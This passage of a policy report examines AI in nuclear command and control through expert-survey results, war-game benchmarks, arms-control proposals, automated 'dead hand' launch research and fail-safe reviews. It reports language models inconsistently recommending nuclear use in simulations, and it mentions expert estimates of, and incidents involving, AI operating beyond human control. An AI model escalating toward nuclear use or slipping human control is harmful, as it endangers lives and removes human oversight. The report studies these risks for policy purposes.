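Inconsistency is the more worrying result for decision support. Jensen and colleagues asked each model every question five times, and all five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation questions. On 24 percent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Two officers who asked the same question could therefore bring a president opposite advice, each with a plausible rationale. The test used a setting that allows considerable randomness and shuffled the answer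 options each time. A military system could be configured to answer more consistently, but that would not improve its advice. Gemini, the most consistent model on escalation, also recommended nuclear use most often.

The benchmark has no human baseline, so it cannot show whether experts would have agreed with one another more often. Its questions also left out options that a real adviser could suggest, such as private signaling or asking for more information.

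### Faster decisions and unintended use

In the survey's warfare section, which went to the full sample, the top military risk was AI that speeds up operational decisions beyond what human commanders can control. Sixty-two percent of respondents placed it in their top three. The question was about military AI in general, but the problem is especially serious in NC3. If one government uses AI to decide faster, its rival may shorten its own procedures for fear of being struck before it can respond. Both could keep a human in the loop but leave that person too little time to question anything. Participants in the 2023 study compared the danger to a stock market "flash crash", in which trading algorithms react to one another with consequences nobody intended.

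AI could also give leaders more time. If software confirmed a launch five minutes sooner, a president could spend those minutes checking it. The participants in the 2023 study wanted AI in NC3 to do this. It helps only if governments use the saved minutes for checking instead of deciding earlier. Shanahan notes that leaders may have only minutes to decide if they plan to launch on warning of an attack, but days or weeks in other crises.

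Most respondents to the survey's nuclear section considered unintended nuclear use or escalation the main danger, ahead of a deliberate attack. They described faulty data, misinterpretation in a crisis and reliance on AI as a "single point of failure" in warning systems. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues label this fear accidental rather than adversarial, but the two categories overlap, because the triggers they list include spoofed data. An enemy could deliberately corrupt a warning system and set off a nuclear exchange that neither government wanted.

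Payne's accident rule shows why such mistakes are hard to contain. A nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 percent chance of becoming one to three steps more extreme, and only the side that took the action learned that the escalation was unintended. In one game, GPT-5.2 chose several tactical strikes that it described as limited to military targets, and the rule turned them into all-out war. Payne invented the probabilities, so they do not estimate how often real accidents happen. But a real government would also see its rival's action without knowing whether anyone had intended it.

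Some respondents worried most about weaker nuclear states. One imagined such a state building an AI-enabled "dead hand", a system that launches automatically if an attack destroys the leadership, which then malfunctions. A government that fears losing its forces in a first strike has a motive to build such a system because it makes retaliation more certain. Payne cites experimental work by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that automated nuclear threats may be more credible because they reduce human control. That may also leave nobody able to stop a launch after a false alarm.

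## What respondents want done, and how the report was received

Most respondents to the nuclear part of the survey want arms control to cover AI in nuclear systems. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked how it should do so, and respondents could choose more than one answer:

- 72 percent chose confidence-building measures specific to AI.
- 62 percent chose red lines, meaning prohibitions on specific uses.
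- 59 percent chose the use of AI to improve treaty verification.
- 26 percent chose reliance on informal norms alone.
- 5 percent thought AI did not belong in arms control at all.

These shares match 28, 24, 23, 10 and 2 people out of 39. Only one more person chose red lines than treaty verification, so the ranking of those two means little. At least 13 people must have chosen both confidence-building measures and red lines.

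### Confidence-building measures

The Institute for Security and Technology's press release gives one example of such a measure, sharing information about AI's integration with NC3. The United States and China could, for instance, tell each other which warning functions use machine-learning models and who checks the output before it reaches a leader. They could also agree on a message to send after a false alarm, so that a government watching its rival's bombers take off would have an explanation other than an attack.

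Governments can start exchanges like these without a treaty. But they can also lie or leave things out, and a suspicious rival may learn little from a statement it cannot check.

Of all 111 respondents, 61 percent wanted the United States to pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons, and 10 percent were opposed. Fourteen people answered "other", and most gave conditional support. Some doubted that anyone could enforce an agreement, and others wanted non-binding norms first. But when respondents rated ways to reduce catastrophic risks from AI, international coordination came last, with 44 percent confident in it. Testing and evaluation came first, at either 74 or 79 percent (the survey report gives both figures). A government can test its own systems without a rival's consent, which may explain some of the gap.

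### Red lines

Support for red lines depends heavily on the question asked. In the warfare section, 96 percent of the full sample agreed that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, and 89 percent agreed that AI should not autonomously control NC3. The 62 percent figure comes from a smaller group, who were asked what arms control should include. An official can firmly oppose automated launch and still doubt that a treaty would stop Russia from adopting it.

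Governments have already endorsed the principle of human control. According to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed it together in 2024. Russia told the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that human judgment plays a decisive role in its nuclear forces. The AI Frontiers article *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that authoritarian leaders are especially unlikely to give up control over launch decisions. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can order a launch. If the article is right, these governments would give up little by accepting a ban on automated launch, and the ban would have little effect.

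Two Soviet systems show that a ban of this kind could miss a lot. The political scientists Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) describe one of them, Dead Hand, in *Out of the Loop*. It used radiation, seismic and air pressure sensors to detect a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it then found no working link to the leadership, it passed launch authority to a lower-level official in a bunker. A human still made the final choice, so Dead Hand would have complied with a rule that only humans may decide.

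A ban on automated launch would not have covered the other system, VRYAN, a computer program that estimated the risk of an American first strike. Soviet officials fed it selective data that tended to confirm what they already believed about US aggressiveness. Its biased estimates contributed to a scare in 1983, when the Soviet Union raised the readiness of its nuclear forces during a NATO exercise.

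Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recount that in July 2026 the US Senate Armed Services Committee approved language barring AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The committee left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to keep AI out of nuclear targeting as well. A red line broader than the committee's would address more of the failures respondents fear, but extending it to warning would rule out the use they consider most beneficial.

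### Treaty verification and the problem of checking a rival's AI

The 59 percent who chose treaty verification want AI to help check limits on the weapons themselves. A model could compare satellite images of missile bases with the numbers a government has declared and flag mismatches for human inspectors. However, few limits are left to check. Schwartz and Horowitz note in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (August 2026) that New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic weapons, has expired and that China could have about 1,500 warheads by 2035, up from roughly 600 today.

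A program that counts missile launchers can also help an attacker find them. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*, AI that tracks other countries' nuclear forces could set off an arms race if governments begin to doubt they could retaliate after an attack. A verification agreement would therefore need rules on how precise the tracking may be and who receives the data.

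Checking how a rival uses AI is harder still. Respondents agreed that robust "AI-verification mechanisms" for NC3 do not yet exist. That phrase could also cover a government's tests of its own systems, but the government controls the equipment used in those tests. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin (2025) lists five principles for using AI responsibly in this field, one of which is to recognize that international verification is difficult. The Federation of American Scientists paper also warns that countries may have no way to verify that humans control each other's weapons.

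The difficulty is that a satellite can photograph a missile silo but not a program running inside a command center. Even if a government let inspectors examine the program, it could install a different version after they left. It would also have good reason to keep them out, because an inspection could reveal weaknesses that a cyberattack could exploit. Schwartz and Horowitz cite war games by Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer in which many players who could attack an opponent's NC3 through a cyber vulnerability did so.

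Inspectors might not know which systems to examine. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, the Arms Control Association's July 2026 remarks, says that the Pentagon plans to integrate nuclear and conventional command systems. An inspection limited to nuclear equipment could then miss an AI tool that feeds both. The association itself is concerned about escalation, since a government could mistake a cyberattack on conventional command systems for an attack on its nuclear arsenal.

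### Arms racing and escalation

Seventy-two percent of respondents were at least moderately concerned that competition over AI in NC3 would intensify an arms race. Outside experts disagree about how far that competition has gone. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, the US, Chinese and Russian militaries are racing to bring AI into both conventional and nuclear command systems.

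In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) describe less urgency, at least in Washington. In June 2026 they revisited their article from two years earlier on the opportunities and risks of AI in the nuclear chain of command. They now say nuclear operations are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which is focusing on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, military operations and office work. Some nuclear work continues, including using AI to protect NC3 from cyberattack.

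If Scharre and Depp are right, the United States is not yet racing to put AI into NC3. That may not reassure China or Russia, which can't inspect American systems but can see the Pentagon adopting AI quickly elsewhere.

Seventy-six percent of respondents expected AI to affect nuclear deterrence or strategic stability, while 12 percent expected no significant change. The 76 percent could include both people who think better warning will calm crises and people who think false alarms will start them. The AI Frontiers article takes the minority view, quoting a study's prediction that AI will have little material impact on nuclear command and control.

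In the full sample, 54 percent of respondents expected AI to increase the risk of escalation between the United States and China, and only 7 percent expected it to reduce that risk. Another 27 percent were uncertain, and most of the remaining 12 percent thought the effect would depend on how countries use AI, which country leads and how the strategic balance changes. The question covered AI in general, so some of the 54 percent may have been thinking of cyberattacks or conventional weapons.

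Experts outside the United States have similar worries. Schwartz and Horowitz cite a 2021 study by Onderco and Zutt, who surveyed 85 experts from around the world and found that a large majority believed emerging technologies such as AI increase the risk of inadvertent nuclear escalation.

### Restricting AI or building capability

Some respondents want to limit AI's role in nuclear decision-making, while others want the national laboratories to build more AI capability. The survey report does not give the size of either group.

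Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that almost no one in the nuclear part of the survey considered the government prepared to manage the technology. If it cannot, the case for restriction is stronger, but so is the case for building laboratories with their own experts and models. In the general part, respondents complained that the government depends on AI companies and has no independent way to evaluate their products. Such laboratories could test a company's claims before anyone put its system into a command center.

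A government could do both by funding work on testing and treaty verification while keeping AI out of decisions about nuclear use. The two would conflict again once a laboratory built an impressive decision-support tool, because commanders would want to use it. A rival might also see the laboratory's work as preparation for using AI in NC3, whatever the official policy.

### Whether AI strengthens deterrence

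Respondents also disagreed about whether AI strengthens nuclear deterrence or reduces reliance on nuclear weapons, and some doubted that any positive outcome was realistic. Better warning and more resilient communications could strengthen deterrence by making retaliation more certain, and better monitoring could at the same time make governments confident enough to keep fewer weapons.

Among outside writers, Lowther and McGiffin take the case for deterrence furthest. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, the two argue that new missiles leave too little time to respond and that the United States may need an automated system to guarantee retaliation. Schwartz and Horowitz studied a more aggressive use of automation, in which a country threatens nuclear attack to protect the gains it made by invading another country.

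They compare a nuclear crisis to a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the car has a better chance of winning, because the other driver can see that only one of them can still swerve. Likewise, a leader who hands the launch decision to a machine cannot back down as easily.

To test this, Schwartz and Horowitz gave British participants a scenario set in 2030. Russia has invaded Estonia and warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against its forces. Participants first read a vague warning, then an explicit threat of nuclear attack. In one version of this threat, Vladimir Putin would make the final decision, while in the other, an AI system would automatically launch a nuclear weapon if it detected the NATO missiles or aircraft.

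Participants in the first study, 800 members of the public, put the chance of Russian nuclear use 12.3 percentage points higher when the threat was automated than when Putin kept control. Twenty percent strongly opposed crossing Russia's red line in the automated version, compared with 10.9 percent in the other. Schwartz and Horowitz had told these participants outright that a computer would make the final decision, which probably enlarged the difference. They removed that statement for a second study of about 1,060 people and a third of 117 members of Parliament.

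They describe the evidence for an advantage from automation as "somewhat inconsistent" across the three studies. In their 2026 article, they hedge less and present automated threats as more credible and more effective. The earlier wording better reflects the strength of the results.

The scenario also made automation easier to believe than it would be in a real crisis. Participants read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on, which a real government might struggle to prove. Verification is therefore a problem both for leaders who want to frighten a rival with automation and for those who want to promise never to use it.

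Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend automated launch, which they consider extremely dangerous. Their results still matter for red lines because they suggest that some governments could gain from breaking a ban on automated launch. The results also complicate the idea that stronger deterrence is a benefit, because in their scenario the country being deterred is trying to defend an ally.

### Making human control work in practice

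The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* appeared on September 17, about two weeks after the survey. In it, Isabelle Williams argues that promising human control is not enough, because AI is already entering the work that informs leaders in a crisis.

She proposes that every nuclear-armed country carry out fail-safe reviews that account for AI. These are regular, independent examinations of how well nuclear systems are protected against accidental, inadvertent or unauthorized use. Williams warns that earlier reviews may have relied on assumptions that no longer hold, for example that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately.

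A fail-safe review has a practical advantage over the measures in the survey's arms control question, because a government can carry one out alone, without trusting a rival or opening its networks to foreign inspectors. Respondents' advice to test first and move slowly also supports such a review. But the review would do little to reassure other countries unless the government shared some of the findings.

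*Arms Control Today*, the Arms Control Association's magazine, covered the international side in November. The association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for cooperative security agreements that turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. One such safeguard might be a rule requiring officers to confirm an AI-assisted warning with a source that does not use the same model. Foreign observers could not inspect the software, but they might be able to watch an exercise in which officers follow the rule. Scharre and Depp also consider the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi a valuable first step that leaves much work to do.

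None of these articles reviews the survey. Schwartz and Horowitz published theirs before it came out, as did Scharre and Depp. Williams's article and the one in *Arms Control Today* came later, but they make their own proposals on the same subject.

### The launch and the response

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues presented their findings at a one-hour online event on September 2, 2026, the day IST released the report. All seven panelists had ties to the project. Five worked with IST as staff or advisers, one came from the Future of Life Institute, which funded the survey, and one came from the Forecasting Research Institute, the survey's other partner. Jim Mitre of RAND, a research organization, gave the keynote, but Mauro's highlights from the event do not quote him.

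The praise IST published came from these partners, so it may be deserved but is not independent. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute said in the press release that the survey should be a "wake up call for policymakers". Bridget Williams of the Forecasting Research Institute, who co-authored the survey, praised the respondents' experience and the richness of the data.

Nuclear weapons received little attention in Mauro's highlights. The main exception was Chaudhry's call for detailed official talks with China on AI in nuclear and other military systems. He wanted the talks to begin around the time of a planned meeting between Donald Trump and Xi.

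IST also overstated one of the survey's main results. It said in its press release that 33 percent of respondents expected AI to operate beyond human control within ten years. In the survey report, 33 percent is the median probability respondents gave to that outcome, so half of them put the chance at 33 percent or higher. At the launch, Tkeshelashvili described respondents as "very confident" that it would happen, which a median of 33 percent does not support.

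She was more careful in the press release. She noted that the survey closed before the summer's loss-of-control incidents, and she described the findings as a baseline for later work.

A week after the launch, in the podcast *AI, Nuclear Command and Control, and Competitive Dynamics*, Reiner and Panda (2026) discussed how AI could change nuclear command in all nine nuclear-armed states. The podcast brought the subject to an audience outside IST, although Reiner heads the institute.

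It is unclear how much journalists, scholars or members of Congress have used the survey's nuclear results. The Senate committee's language on nuclear launch closely resembles the statement 96 percent of respondents supported, but the committee approved that language more than a month before IST published the survey.
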